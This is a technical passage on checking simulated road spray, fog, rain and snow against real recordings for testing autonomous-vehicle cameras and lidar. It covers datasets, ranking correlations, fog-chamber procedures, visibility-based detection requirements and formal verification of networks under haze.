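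Spray from lorries can be much worse. Walz and colleagues cite a 1998 trial in which a lorry at 60 km/h weakened lidar signals by up to 20 decibels, leaving as little as 1% of the power. In the cluster model, a pulse would have to cross about 115 m of clusters each way to lose that much. Testers should therefore not simulate a lorry's spray with a model fitted to a small car and a van.

Another approach reconstructs real spray plumes and adds them to recordings made in clear weather. *Reconstruction and Synthesis of Lidar Point Clouds of Spray* (Shih, Liao and colleagues, 2022) matches precomputed simulations of particle movement to measured spray, varies them and casts lidar beams through the result. The measured spray comes from the Waymo recordings, and most of it is mixed with rain, so an added plume may include some falling drops.

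Fluid dynamics can predict how a new body shape changes the plume. *Characterisation of the Tyre Spray Ejected Downstream of a Bluff Automotive Body* (2022) compares a simplified square-backed car with one whose rear sides taper by 20°. The taper significantly changed both the wake and the spray cloud. The tester still has to specify how much water leaves the tyre and the sizes of the drops. In an experiment under the same title, Crickmore, Garmory and Butcher released UV-doped water behind a model's rear wheel and photographed slices of the plume to provide data for checking such calculations. They left the effect of the spray on sensors to later simulations. Ozarkar and colleagues included the sensors and found that other vehicles worsened the effect of rain on both camera and lidar.

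### Comparing a simulated plume with SemanticSpray++

To check a simulated plume, a tester needs recordings with labelled spray. *SemanticSpray++* (Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues, 2024) provides 36 such scenes, selected from the raw recordings in *Road Spray in Lidar and Radar Data for Individual Moving Objects* (2022). A car with lidar, radar and a camera follows a small car or a large van along an airstrip, at a distance of 20 to 30 m and at speeds from 50 to 130 km/h in steps of 10 km/h. Each lidar point has an intensity from 0 to 255 and a label of background, vehicle or noise, which is mostly spray.

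The tester recreates a scene with the same vehicle type, speed, gap and lidar scan pattern, and then compares:

| Property | What to measure in both plumes | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Point count | Spray points per scan, and points left on the vehicle | Wrong amount of water, or too little weakening of the beams |
| Extent | Length, width and height of the region with 90% of the spray points | Wrong drag, wind or lifetime |
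| Intensity | Share of spray points at each value | Spray that a filter removes too easily |
| Clustering | Number and size of clusters, with the same algorithm settings | A smooth plume that no detector would mistake for a car |
| Change over time | Speed and lifetime of clusters | Points that flicker at random, which object tracking would reject |

A spray simulation can match real measurements in one property but not in another. The cluster model mostly produced a realistic number of spray points, within the spread of the real measurements, though it produced too few at 100 and 110 km/h on the wettest road. But between about 80 and 110 km/h, some simulated points were further from the sensor than the real ones, which means the beams lost too little light in the simulated plume.

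The scenes appear to come from the same recordings used to fit that model, so they are not an independent check of it. They also contain no lorries. At these distances the following car is often behind the densest part of the plume, so the scenes are less informative about the film that forms when another vehicle cuts in close ahead.

Spray may contribute little to low detection scores on these scenes. Piroli and colleagues tested PointPillars, a lidar detector trained on the nuScenes dataset, and it scored an mAP of 37%. After further training on scans from the same recordings without spray, it scored 82%. About 70% of the original shortfall from 100% therefore came from differences other than spray, such as the position of the sensor. Spray still caused false detections after this training. A network that labels every point, also trained on nuScenes, most often mislabeled spray as man-made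 structures or trucks.

### Results on real spray

Linnhoff and colleagues trained two detectors on clear recordings with simulated spray and tested them on 1,463 real scans from a closed motorway track. Some runs took place just after rain, and others on a road watered almost to the point of aquaplaning. The table gives the average precision for vehicles within 50 m, in per cent, averaged over three training runs. The filter deletes isolated points before detection:

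| Detector and road | Clear data only | Filter | Fog model | Rain model (LISA) | Spray and wet road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN, after rain | 58.0 | 52.5 | 43.3 | 67.7 | 75.4 |
| PV-RCNN, watered | 51.3 | 55.5 | 47.9 | 56.2 | 59.4 |
| Voxel-RCNN, after rain | 61.0 | 49.4 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 61.7 |
| Voxel-RCNN, watered | 56.2 | 54.7 | 55.2 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Simulated spray gave the best score in every row and barely changed the scores in clear weather. PV-RCNN gained 17 points, far more than the gains from simulated fog and snow in real weather, mainly because it had lower confidence in false objects. But Voxel-RCNN gained less than a point on the same scans, and the runs after rain cover only three combinations of vehicle and speed. The rain model, which has no plume, gave PV-RCNN more than half of its gain. Linnhoff and colleagues always combined the plume with the wet-road model,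 so their results don't show how much the plume contributed.

Shih and colleagues also report a significant improvement on real spray after training on their replayed plumes. The evidence for the CARLA method is weaker. Its researchers trained PointPillars on 16,000 sunny Waymo scans plus 1,600 rainy ones, either real or simulated. On real rainy scans, the detector trained with simulated rainy scans scored about 2 points higher than the one trained with real ones under a lenient standard for box overlap, but about 2 points lower for three-dimensional boxes under a strict standard. Its strict score on sunny scans was 6.5 points higher, which spray can't explain. The experiment also didn't include a detector trained only on sunny scans or a test on spray without rain.

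As with simulated fog and rain, these training gains don't show whether a false object in a simulated plume would also appear in a real one.

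## Checking a weather model against real weather

A paper may call its simulated weather realistic for any of four reasons: people find the images convincing, measurements of the images match those of real images, several perception systems rank in the same order in simulated and real weather, or one system misses the same objects in both. A weather model can pass one of these checks and fail another.

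| Check | What the tester compares | What a pass supports | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Opinions of simulated and real pictures | The pictures have no obvious faults | Whether the weather has the stated strength |
| Measured quantities | Contrast, noise and lidar points at known distances | Labelling the test with a visibility or rainfall rate | Whether the remaining errors affect a detector |
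| Ranking | Scores of several systems in both kinds of weather | Choosing between systems | How well any of them works in real weather |
| Failures | The objects that one system misses in both | Using simulated failures to predict real ones | Other systems, scenes and weather |

Becker and colleagues point out that benchmark overlays are stress tests, while physics-based simulations try to approximate real conditions and vary with distance, density or visibility. A tester can't compare an overlay's severity level with a meter reading, so ranking is the most useful check for an overlay.

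### Ranking networks with overlays

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether overlays rank networks in the same order as real weather does. They took networks trained on Cityscapes photographs to label every pixel, and scored each one on two sets of images. One set was Cityscapes photographs altered with the 15 effects of ImageNet-C at severity 3. The other was ACDC (the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences), which contains real driving photographs taken in fog, in rain, in snow and at night.

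They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation:

| Overlay | Real condition | Correlation | Pairs of networks in the right order | 95% range of the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 77% | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83% | 0.72 to 0.94 |
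| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74% | 0.40 to 0.84 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61% | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59% | −0.13 to 0.60 |

The percentages come from the formula ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation, which assumes that the scores have a two-dimensional normal distribution. The ranges assume 26 independent networks, the number of combinations the paper lists for Cityscapes. Many of those networks are versions of the same design, so the true ranges are probably wider.

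The fog overlay is only slightly better than guessing, which would put 50% of pairs in the right order. Overlaid snow does much better and passes the ranking check, even though Agnihotri and colleagues note that it looks different from real snow to a person.

The frost effect lays a partly transparent picture of frost over the photograph. Neither this effect nor the fog overlay depends on distance, so that can't be the only reason the fog overlay does worse. Frost's advantage could also be due to chance, since the two ranges overlap. The weak result for night is less surprising, because the brightness effect in ImageNet-C makes pictures lighter.

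From the correlation of 0.759, Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers don't need to go out and photograph such conditions. But some networks are simply better than others in any weather, and this alone would produce a correlation. A tester can allow for it with the partial correlation, which compares overlay scores o and real-weather scores w among networks with equal clear-weather scores c:

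r(o,w given c) = (r_ow − r_oc · r_wc) / √((1 − r_oc²)(1 − r_wc²))

If overlay scores and real-weather scores each had a correlation of 0.85 with clear-weather scores, the correlation of 0.759 between them would shrink to 0.13 after controlling for clear-weather scores. The overlays would then add little to what we could predict from clear-weather scores alone. Agnihotri and colleagues don't report how well clear-weather scores predict scores on ACDC, so we can't tell how much of their correlation would remain.

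Their evidence also comes from only one severity level and only networks that label pixels. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same university, repeats the claim that overlays can stand in for real conditions. It also covers 61 object detectors, but tests them only on computed effects.

A study of a different task found mixed results. *Failure or Drift?* (2026) compares DROID-SLAM and DPVO, two programs that work out a camera's path from its video. The simulations combined a change of contrast with rain, fog or altered brightness:

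| Simulated condition | Lead of DROID-SLAM | Real condition | Lead of DROID-SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 18.0 m | Rain | 16.4 m |
| Fog | 2.3 m | Winter | 5.2 m |
| Altered brightness | 5.5 m | Cloudy evening | −10.9 m |

The simulations picked the better program in two of three conditions, but random guessing would do at least that well half the time. DROID-SLAM ranked first in every simulation, so a tester who always chose it would have been right just as often. In the evening case, two simulations agreed perfectly on how DPVO's error changed with severity, yet the simulated ranking was still wrong. Agreement between simulations therefore can't replace real recordings. None of the simulations predicted the size of the real errors.

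### Why a ranking can't identify failures

The correlation between simulated and real scores doesn't change if every simulated score shifts by the same amount. Suppose three detectors score 70, 60 and 50 in simulated fog and 40, 30 and 20 in real fog. The correlation is 1, and a developer who picks the first detector has chosen correctly. But a developer who needs a score of at least 60 would approve the first two detectors, which score only 40 and 30 in real fog.

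Scores also don't show which objects a detector missed. If it misses 30 of 100 pedestrians in simulated fog and 30 of the same 100 in real fog, its two scores are equal, whether it missed the same 30 people both times or two groups with nobody in common. If the misses were unrelated, about nine people would be in both groups. A uniform blend could produce equal scores from different misses by hiding too many near pedestrians and too few distant ones.

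The choice of score also affects the ranking. *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) tested 26 crowd-counting networks on images altered with 23 computed effects. The networks' ranking changed depending on whether the score was error on clear images, error on altered images or the relative increase in error from clear to altered images. A tester should therefore choose the score before comparing simulated and real weather, and use the same one for both.

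### Clear2Fog: raters and detectors disagree

Mohamed and Huang asked 22 people with no special expertise to compare the realism of their Clear2Fog images with that of images from Multifog KITTI, an older simulated dataset. Each person saw 20 clear KITTI photographs, each with a foggy version from both sources. The two versions had the same visibility, between 20 and 80 m. People judged the Clear2Fog version more realistic in 92.95% of the 440 comparisons.

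This is strong evidence that Clear2Fog looks better than the older simulation, but people never compared it with a photograph of real fog, so they could have preferred it even if both simulations looked wrong. Tremblay and colleagues avoided this problem in their rating study of rain by including real photographs.

Mohamed and Huang then asked whether the better-looking fog made better training data. They trained detectors on simulated fog, trained them further on real foggy photographs from Seeing Through Fog, and tested them on other real photographs from the same dataset. The scores are averages of three training runs, with the standard deviation:

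| Simulated fog used first | mAP in real fog |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2553 ± 0.0023 |
| Clear2Fog, 50 m visibility | 0.2587 ± 0.0107 |
| Clear2Fog, 20–80 m visibility | 0.2720 ± 0.0139 |
| Multifog KITTI, 20–80 m visibility | 0.2787 ± 0.0107 |

The fog that people liked less had the highest average, but the differences between the three simulated sets were too small to be significant. Mohamed and Huang suggest that people judge the colour and consistency of the whole scene, while detectors rely on features that help them recognise objects.

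However, the two experiments compared different images. In the rating study, the datasets differed in both distance estimates and atmospheric light. In the training experiment, Mohamed and Huang used the same distance estimates for both datasets, so only the atmospheric light differed. That experiment therefore shows that the fog's colour and brightness made little difference to the detector, but not whether distance errors would affect it. Those errors do the most damage in distant regions and the sky, where people especially preferred Clear2Fog.

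The settings used for further training can also reverse the result. In another experiment, Mohamed and Huang first trained detectors either on Clear2Fog images made from Waymo recordings or on Multifog KITTI. They then varied the learning rate, which sets how much the network changes at each step. Multifog KITTI gave the lowest score at the default rate (0.2357, compared with 0.2450 and 0.2487 for the two Clear2Fog sets) but the highest at ten times that rate (0.2670, compared with 0.2567 and 0.2610). A tester who tried only one rate would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which fog was generally better for training.

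### Real fog without further training

Mohamed and Huang also tested detectors that had never trained on real fog. They trained each detector on 270,000 Waymo images, either clear or with Clear2Fog's fog, and tested it on all 1,140 foggy photographs they had selected from Seeing Through Fog:

| Training images | mAP in real fog |
|---|---|
| Clear | 0.0653 ± 0.0006 |
| Simulated fog, 150 m visibility | 0.0630 ± 0.0010 |
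| Simulated fog, 50–300 m visibility | 0.0590 ± 0.0010 |

Both fog-trained detectors did worse than the one trained on clear images. In the same experiment with the older dataset, the detector trained on Multifog KITTI scored 0.0597 and the one trained on clear KITTI scored 0.0603, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Both Clear2Fog detectors had scored about 0.32 in simulated fog of 150 m, so high scores in simulated fog didn't carry over to these photographs.

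The simulated fog may not account for the whole drop from 0.32 to 0.06, because the photographs also came from another dataset, with different cameras, roads and labelling. Testing the clear-trained detector on clear-weather photographs from Seeing Through Fog would separate these causes. If it scored only 0.08 on them, the change of dataset would explain most of the drop, and fog training could recover very little. Differences other than weather also caused most of the lidar detector's shortfall on the SemanticSpray++ scenes.

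The very low scores also make the ranking hard to interpret. The clear-trained detector beat the two fog-trained ones by only 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points. These gaps are larger than the variation between training runs, but that variation doesn't reflect the choice of photographs. A few objects or a different way of drawing boxes could change the order. The result still counts against the claim that training on simulated fog is enough for real fog.

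Training experiments are common because they don't require weather measurements. Hahner and colleagues found that training on simulated fog improved lidar detection in real fog, and Tremblay and colleagues found a similar gain with rendered rain. But *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) shows why such gains are poor evidence of realism. A network trained on clear ACDC images and real fog scored 44.6 on ACDC's foggy images, while one trained on clear images and generated fog scored 46.5. If these gains measured realism, the generated fog would be more realistic than real fog. Real snow and rain images also improved the fog score more than real fog images did. Varied or difficult images can improve a network even if they don't resemble the weather in the test.

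### Image editors and AI judges

Generative image editors do well when judged on appearance. In the study by Ruck and colleagues at the company Advai, the AI judges accepted an average of 94.8% of images from Alibaba's editor across all conditions, against 26.3% from imgaug, the better of the two filter libraries. The advantage came mainly from rain, snow and night. For fog alone, the editor's acceptance rate was only 1.5 times that of the better library, compared with about 3.6 times overall.

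The judges also looked at real ACDC photographs and accepted 99% of the fog images and all of the night images, but only 93.3% of the rain and 91.7% of the snow. Two editors scored 92.5% for snow, slightly above the real photographs. Real snow can be light and hard to see, so an editor may score well by exaggerating it. Tests with exaggerated snow could then produce failures that ordinary snow wouldn't cause.

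The result also depends on the judge. Google's Gemini model accepted 99.4% of the real photographs but only 43.8% of the altered ones, including those from the filter libraries. The other two judges accepted 92–97% of the real photographs and 72–76% of the altered ones. Gemini may have detected faults that the other two missed, so their agreement doesn't prove that an image is realistic.

Ruck and colleagues also used CLIP, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, to measure how far each altered picture was from real pictures of the same weather. The images from OpenAI's editor were closest, with an average distance of 46.5, although the judges ranked them third. The imgaug images averaged 201.5, and real photographs that the researchers had set aside averaged between 0.2 and 3.2, depending on the weather. Some of the gap is unavoidable because the altered pictures began as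 clear-day scenes.

Neither method shows whether an editor can produce a requested amount of weather. Ruck and colleagues leave this control to future work, so an instruction such as "heavy fog" doesn't correspond to a known visibility. A tester can estimate the visibility afterwards with the same contrast check used for computed fog, as long as the estimated α is about the same at different distances.

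Changes to the scene are another problem. The judges rejected about 14% of the images from OpenAI's editor, and 74% of those rejections were solely for altered content. The judges may also have overlooked small changes that would matter in a detection test, such as a missing pedestrian in the distance.

### Recordings with measured weather

ACDC and Seeing Through Fog are useful for checking appearance and ranking on real roads. They are less useful for comparing individual failures, which requires the same objects in the same positions, with and without the weather. ACDC includes clear-weather photographs of roughly the same places, but they were taken at other times, so the traffic is different.

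Fog chambers make this check possible. The Seeing Through Fog dataset includes 1,500 chamber measurements and 12,000 road samples, according to Princeton's *Adverse Weather Driving Datasets*. Researchers built four road scenes in the Cerema chamber in Clermont-Ferrand for *CNN-based Lidar Point Cloud De-Noising in Adverse Weather* (2019). They recorded each scene with lidar in fog with 10–100 m visibility, in rain of 15, 33 and 55 mm per hour, and in clear air.

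In those recordings, the number of points from fog or rain changed with the visibility or rainfall rate, but the total of weather points and remaining valid points stayed the same as in clear air. A simulation of that sensor in that chamber should give the same total. Hahner and colleagues' fog program would pass this check because it never deletes a point. On an open road, where objects are further away and many beams point at the sky, the total may differ.

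A chamber is also too short to test distant objects. Denser fog can partly compensate, because transmission depends only on the product αd. An object 20 m away in fog with 20 m visibility keeps 5% of its contrast, the same as an object 100 m away in fog with 100 m visibility. But the nearer object looks five times as large to a camera, and the laser echo from a large surface is weakened 25 times less by spreading. The denser fog also returns more laser light from close to the sensor. Matching contrast in a chamber is therefore not enough to validate detection at 100 m.

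*REHEARSE* (Poledna, Dreschler and colleagues, 2024) combines recordings from the Cerema chamber and the outdoor CARISSMA track in Germany. It provides data from two kinds of lidar, a radar, an ordinary camera and a thermal camera, together with measured drop sizes, wind and visibility. ROADVIEW, the research project behind the dataset, chose the two sites because they complement each other. According to *Test Sites*, the targets on the track stood 27, 55, 82 and 109 m from the sensors, and a satellite positioning system measured their locations to within about 2 cm.

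*REHEARSE-3D* (Raisuddin, Holmblad and colleagues, 2025) labels the track recordings from one lidar and the radar, which contain 9.2 billion points in 143 sequences. Sprinklers produced rain at 10, 25 and 50 mm per hour. The researchers also added simulated rain at the same three rates to the recordings made in clear weather. Their program fills in the beams that returned nothing, so a simulated drop can appear in front of empty sky.

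A tester shouldn't rely on the nominal rainfall rate, because the measured rate varied along the track. At a nominal 10 mm per hour, it ranged from 8 to 14 mm per hour over the first 80 m and fell below 2 mm per hour beyond that. The heaviest rain covered at most 28 m of the track. If a lidar beam passes through those 28 m to reach a target 109 m away, the echo keeps about 80% of its strength by the rain formula used in LISA. A simulation that fills all 109 m with rain would leave only 41%, and the tester might wrongly blame the model for the difference.

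Raisuddin and colleagues label a point as rain if it lies above the road, within the road's outline and outside the boxes around known objects. A false point inside a car's box therefore counts as part of the car, and one beyond the edge of the road counts as background. A tester who compares point counts should label the simulated points by the same rule.

### A checking procedure

The following procedure covers measured quantities, ranking and failures. It works for fog in a chamber, and for rain on a track if testers add a rain gauge and a drop-size meter.

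1. Place cars, dummies and a pair of black and white panels at several distances, and measure their positions. Record the scene in clear air with all the sensors.
2. Add the weather without moving anything. Use several visibility meters along the line of sight, because one meter may miss a dense or thin patch. Log the camera's exposure and keep the panels dry.
3. Calculate α from the panels and compare it with the meters. If they disagree, resolve this before judging the simulation.
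4. Use part of the recordings to set values that can't be measured directly, such as the lidar's response to a dark surface. Then fix these values and keep the other distances and visibilities for the check.
5. Simulate the measured weather on the clear recording. Compare the contrast at each panel, the image noise, the number and position of false lidar points, and the strength of the remaining echoes.
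6. Run several detectors on the real and simulated recordings, and compare their rankings.
7. For each detector, list the objects it finds in clear air, and compare which of them it misses in real and in simulated weather.

Step 4 keeps some recordings separate so that a model can't pass merely because it was fitted to the data used to test it. Hahner and colleagues criticise an earlier lidar fog model because it was designed only to reproduce measurements from one 30 m chamber.

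The match in step 5 can't be more exact than the measurements. At a visibility of 100 m, an object 50 m away should keep 22% of its contrast. If the visibility meter may be wrong by 10%, the correct figure could be from 19% to 26%, so a simulation within that range passes. Simple picture statistics are a much weaker test. Hasan and Peng, for example, chose rain settings that kept contrast and colour saturation within the range of real rainy photographs. A uniform blend could meet the same standard for fog and still be wrong at almost every distance.

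Step 6 needs more systems than many testers have. With five detectors, a measured correlation of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.99. A tester with only two or three detectors should report the size of each difference in both simulated and real weather instead of a correlation.

For step 7, suppose a detector finds 200 objects in clear air, with these results once the weather is added:

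| | Missed in simulated fog | Found in simulated fog |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in real fog | 40 | 20 |
| Found in real fog | 10 | 130 |

Of the 50 simulated failures, 40 (80%) also occur in real fog. The simulation predicts 40 of the 60 real failures (67%). If the two sets of failures were unrelated, they would share only about 15 objects. With 50 simulated failures, the 95% confidence interval for the 80% figure is roughly 67% to 89%. Each object in each position should count only once, because repeated frames of the same parked car are not independent tests.

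Two comparisons help interpret these figures. The tester can record the real fog twice at the same visibility and see how many failures the two recordings share. If they share only 85%, a simulation that reaches 80% is nearly as good as a repeat of the real test. The tester can also try a simple rule, such as predicting that the detector will miss everything beyond 60 m. If the rule predicts the failures as well as the simulation does, the simulation adds nothing beyond the effect of distance.

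None of the studies above makes this object-by-object comparison. Even if a model passed it in a chamber, the result would apply only to parked objects, short distances and the chamber's lighting. To test the model against fog on the road, a tester can leave a camera and lidar at a junction that often has fog, with a visibility meter beside them. The tester can then make the same comparison using parked cars, signs and traffic lights that stay in place from a clear hour to a foggy one, at distances too long for any chamber.

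## Stating what the system should still do, and proving it

A detector that misses a car in fog has failed only if the car was still visible enough to find. Many metamorphic tests ignore visibility and require the same output as in clear weather. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025) add snow that partly hides the road and still expect a network's output to stay within a fixed tolerance. DeepTest's steering rule likewise allows the same error in thick fog as in thin fog.

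At a visibility of 100 m, a car 150 m away keeps about 1% of its contrast. A detector that reports this car in the clear picture but not in the foggy one breaks the rule, although nothing is wrong with the detector. If it still reports the car in the foggy picture, the tester should check whether the simulated fog left some trace of the car that real fog would remove.

A changed output can still be a useful warning. Zhang and colleagues used broken relations to predict crashes in a driving simulator. The snow relation flagged 141 of 196 crashes and gave false alarms in 72 of 480 cases without a crash. But this doesn't show that the network's output should have stayed the same in the snow.

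### A requirement based on distance and contrast

The following requirement is a derivation from the image equation, not a published standard. Contrast here means the difference in linear brightness between an object and the fog behind it, divided by the brightness of the fog. An object half as bright as the fog starts with a contrast C₀ of 0.5. At a distance d, the remaining contrast is

C = C₀ · exp(−αd)

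If a detector needs a contrast of at least C_min, it should find the object at every distance up to

d_max = ln(C₀/C_min)/α

For a visibility of 100 m (α = 0.03), a C₀ of 0.5 and a C_min of 0.05, d_max is ln(10)/0.03, or about 77 m.

The tester can compare this with the car's stopping distance. A car at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a reaction time of 1 s travels 25 m before it brakes. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 25²/(2 × 6) = 52 m, which makes 77 m in total. The car can therefore stop in time, but with no margin. On a slippery road that allows only 4 m/s², it would need 103 m. At a visibility of 50 m, d_max halves to 38 m, and a car braking at 6 m/s² can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at about 59 km/h or less.

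The threshold of 0.05 is an assumption. It matches the convention in the definition of visibility, but no one has shown that a particular detector needs exactly this contrast. The choice has a large effect on d_max, shown here for a visibility of 100 m:

| Object | C₀ | C_min = 0.02 | C_min = 0.05 | C_min = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly black car | 0.9 | 127 m | 96 m | 73 m |
| Mid-grey car | 0.5 | 107 m | 77 m | 54 m |
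| Pale van | 0.2 | 77 m | 46 m | 23 m |

A detector may also spot a pale van from further away than its paint alone would allow, because its tyres and windows are dark. Small objects probably need more contrast than large ones. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 m wide covers 23 pixels at 77 m, while a pedestrian 0.5 m wide covers 6 or 7. Testers should therefore measure the contrast threshold at several sizes, using recordings in which they know the contrast of each object.

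The threshold shouldn't come from the detector under test, because a poor detector would then get an easy requirement. Human vision is one independent standard. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) require a vision system to cope with any change to an image that doesn't affect people's decisions. About 2,000 people took part in their experiments on recognising cars in altered images. The researchers measured how much visual information each alteration removed, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a frost overlay, they concluded that a system's accuracy should not fall until the change exceeds 0.84.

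They also define a version that needs no labels, in which the system must keep its original answers. For frost, this applies up to a change of 0.91. Both versions improve on "same output" because they stop applying once people begin to struggle. However, the measure gives one number for the whole picture. In fog, the road nearby can stay clear while a distant pedestrian disappears, so a tester can't use it to decide which objects the system should still find. Both versions also apply to averages over many images, so they allow failures on individual ones. A tester could instead show people cars and pedestrians of known size and contrast, and set C_min to the contrast at which people start to miss them.

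Missed objects beyond d_max should not count as failures. This matters for datasets such as FogDrive, where Panwar and colleagues label vehicles out to 100 m at every fog density. Missing an object within d_max is a failure even if the detector also misses it in the clear picture, where fog can't be the cause. The requirement should also forbid new false detections at any distance.

Once d_max is shorter than the stopping distance, the car has to slow down, so it needs an estimate of how far it can see. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested small vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. At all five severities of ImageNet-C's fog, their accuracy stayed within 5 percentage points of its clear-weather value. When the researchers set the fog by visibility instead, the models still worked down to about 60 m but failed below about 12 to 16 m, assuming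 that the distances in the pictures were correct. The results suggest that the smallest models' stated confidence and a general "I don't know" option may be poor guides to when visibility is too low. The paper proposes, but does not test, using a separate visibility estimate to decide when the system should not answer.

### DeepCert: a proof for uniform haze

A test covers a limited number of fog densities, and a system can fail at one in between. Formal verification covers a whole range at once by using the network's weights to calculate which outputs are possible.

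Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, did this for image classifiers and uniform haze. They compute each pixel as

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

where x is the original pixel, C is the fog colour, and ε runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (nothing but fog colour). This is the uniform blend, with a transmission of 1 − ε everywhere. They then give the verifier Marabou four conditions:

1. The outputs are those of the network.
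2. ε lies between 0 and a chosen limit p.
3. Every pixel follows the haze equation with the same ε.
4. Some wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one.

If no values satisfy all four, the network gives the correct label at every haze level up to p. If Marabou finds values that do, they give a haze level at which the network can fail.

A picture of a truck from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, shows why this can matter. A network first mistook the truck for a car at an ε of 0.0723. It was right again at 0.18 and 0.2, then mistook the truck for a bird at 0.365. Ordinary testing found only the failure at 0.365 because it used a binary search, which tries 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75, and keeps halving the interval. The network was wrong at 0.5 but right at 0.25, so the search never tested values below 0.25.

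Such cases were rare in this study. Verification and testing agreed every time for 30 traffic-sign images, and Paterson and colleagues reported only one exception for CIFAR-10, the truck. They verified only their smallest networks, on images of 32 × 32 pixels. The network that failed on the truck classified 49% of clear CIFAR-10 images correctly.

Proofs about haze also reveal differences between networks that do equally well in a more common kind of proof, in which every pixel can change independently by a small amount. For one speed-limit sign, two networks both tolerated changes of 0.002 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, but one tolerated haze up to an ε of 0.451 and the other only up to 0.225.

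### Why a straight line is convenient

As ε increases, every pixel moves in a straight line from its original value to the fog colour, so ε is the only unknown in the image. Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The output of such a network along a line of images consists of straight pieces, which a verifier can handle exactly. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, give an algorithm that finds where each piece begins and ends, and so characterises the network's output at every point on the line.

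The same property helps with repairing networks. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a digit classifier whose accuracy falls to 20% in MNIST-C's fog. Its method can alter the network so that it provably classifies every image between a clear digit and its foggy version correctly.

DeepCert's guarantee applies to one image, one fog colour and one unit-free haze scale. If everything in the picture is at the same distance d, the tester can convert ε to a visibility:

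V = 3d / −ln(1 − ε)

For the speed-limit sign above, at an assumed distance of 30 m, the two networks would tolerate visibilities down to about 150 m and 350 m. The conversion from ε to visibility is reasonable for a close crop of a sign, but only if pixel values are proportional to light. In a full road scene, objects lie at many distances, so no single visibility corresponds to ε.

A proof can also certify an answer that is correct by luck. Both of Paterson and colleagues' convolutional networks, their most accurate type, labelled a plain fog-coloured image as one particular speed limit. For signs with that limit, they stayed largely correct however thick the haze became, even when no sign was visible. Limiting ε to values at which the sign is still readable would avoid counting this as robustness.

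### Extending the proof to fog that depends on distance

The method below is a derivation that combines the image equation with existing verifiers, and none of the studies cited here has tested it. Each pixel i has its own distance dᵢ, but all pixels share one α:

xᵢ(α) = A + (Jᵢ − A) · exp(−αdᵢ)

There is still only one unknown, but each pixel now follows a curve. A simple way to handle the curves is to calculate each pixel's lowest and highest values and have the verifier check every combination. If one pixel is at 10 m and another at 100 m, and α is between 0 and 0.03, the near pixel's transmission ranges from 0.74 to 1 and the far pixel's from 0.05 to 1. If the verifier treats them independently, it will include an image in which the near pixel is perfectly clear and the far one has a transmission of 0.05.

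No uniform fog can produce that picture, because the transmission at 100 m is always the tenth power of the transmission at 10 m. A far pixel at 0.05 therefore requires a near pixel at 0.74. The independent ranges include every real fog along with impossible ones, so a proof over them would still be valid. But if the network fails only on the impossible pictures, the proof won't succeed, and the tester will learn nothing about real fog.

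Splitting the range of α removes many of these pictures:

| Range of α | Transmission at 10 m | Transmission at 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.03, not split | 0.74–1 | 0.05–1 |
| 0 to 0.01 | 0.90–1 | 0.37–1 |
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.82–0.90 | 0.14–0.37 |
| 0.02 to 0.03 | 0.74–0.82 | 0.05–0.14 |

The verifier now checks the last three rows separately. A far pixel at 0.05 can occur only with a near pixel between 0.74 and 0.82, so the verifier no longer checks the impossible picture. For these two pixels, the three smaller ranges contain 35% of the combinations in the unsplit range, measured by area. Splitting the range into thirty equal pieces would reduce that to less than 4%.

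A better method also keeps the link between pixels within each piece. With 30 pieces, replacing the curve of any pixel up to 100 m away with a straight line changes the pixel by at most about a third of a grey level. The tester can therefore use a straight line like DeepCert's in each piece, from one computed fog to the next slightly denser one. Every pixel also needs a small allowance for the difference between the line and the curve, or the calculation would not be a proof. The sky and distant buildings change fastest in thin fog, so the pieces covering thin fog should be narrower.

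Existing software has most of the necessary parts. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (2019) puts an extra layer in front of a network to compute changes of hue, brightness, contrast or rotation, and a standard verifier checks the combined network. The fog equation could serve as such a layer. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the verifier α,β-CROWN supports a wide range of nonlinear functions and network types, including the transformers common in recent models. It computes straight-line upper and lower bounds on the network's output. If these are inconclusive, it splits the range and tries again, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains, and it can process tens of thousands of pieces at once.

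The distance-based requirement determines which fogs the proof should cover. For an object 50 m away with a contrast of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.05, the upper limit of α is ln(10)/50 = 0.046, which corresponds to a visibility of 65 m. If the same object is 100 m away, the limit is 0.023, a visibility of 130 m. The proof need not cover denser fog, because the detector is not required to find the object there.

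### When the distances are uncertain

The image depends only on the product αd, so a scale error in the distances is easy to include by widening the range of α. If the estimated distances may all be up to 20% too short, the true distances may be up to 1.25 times the estimates, so the tester raises the upper limit of α from 0.030 to 0.0375.

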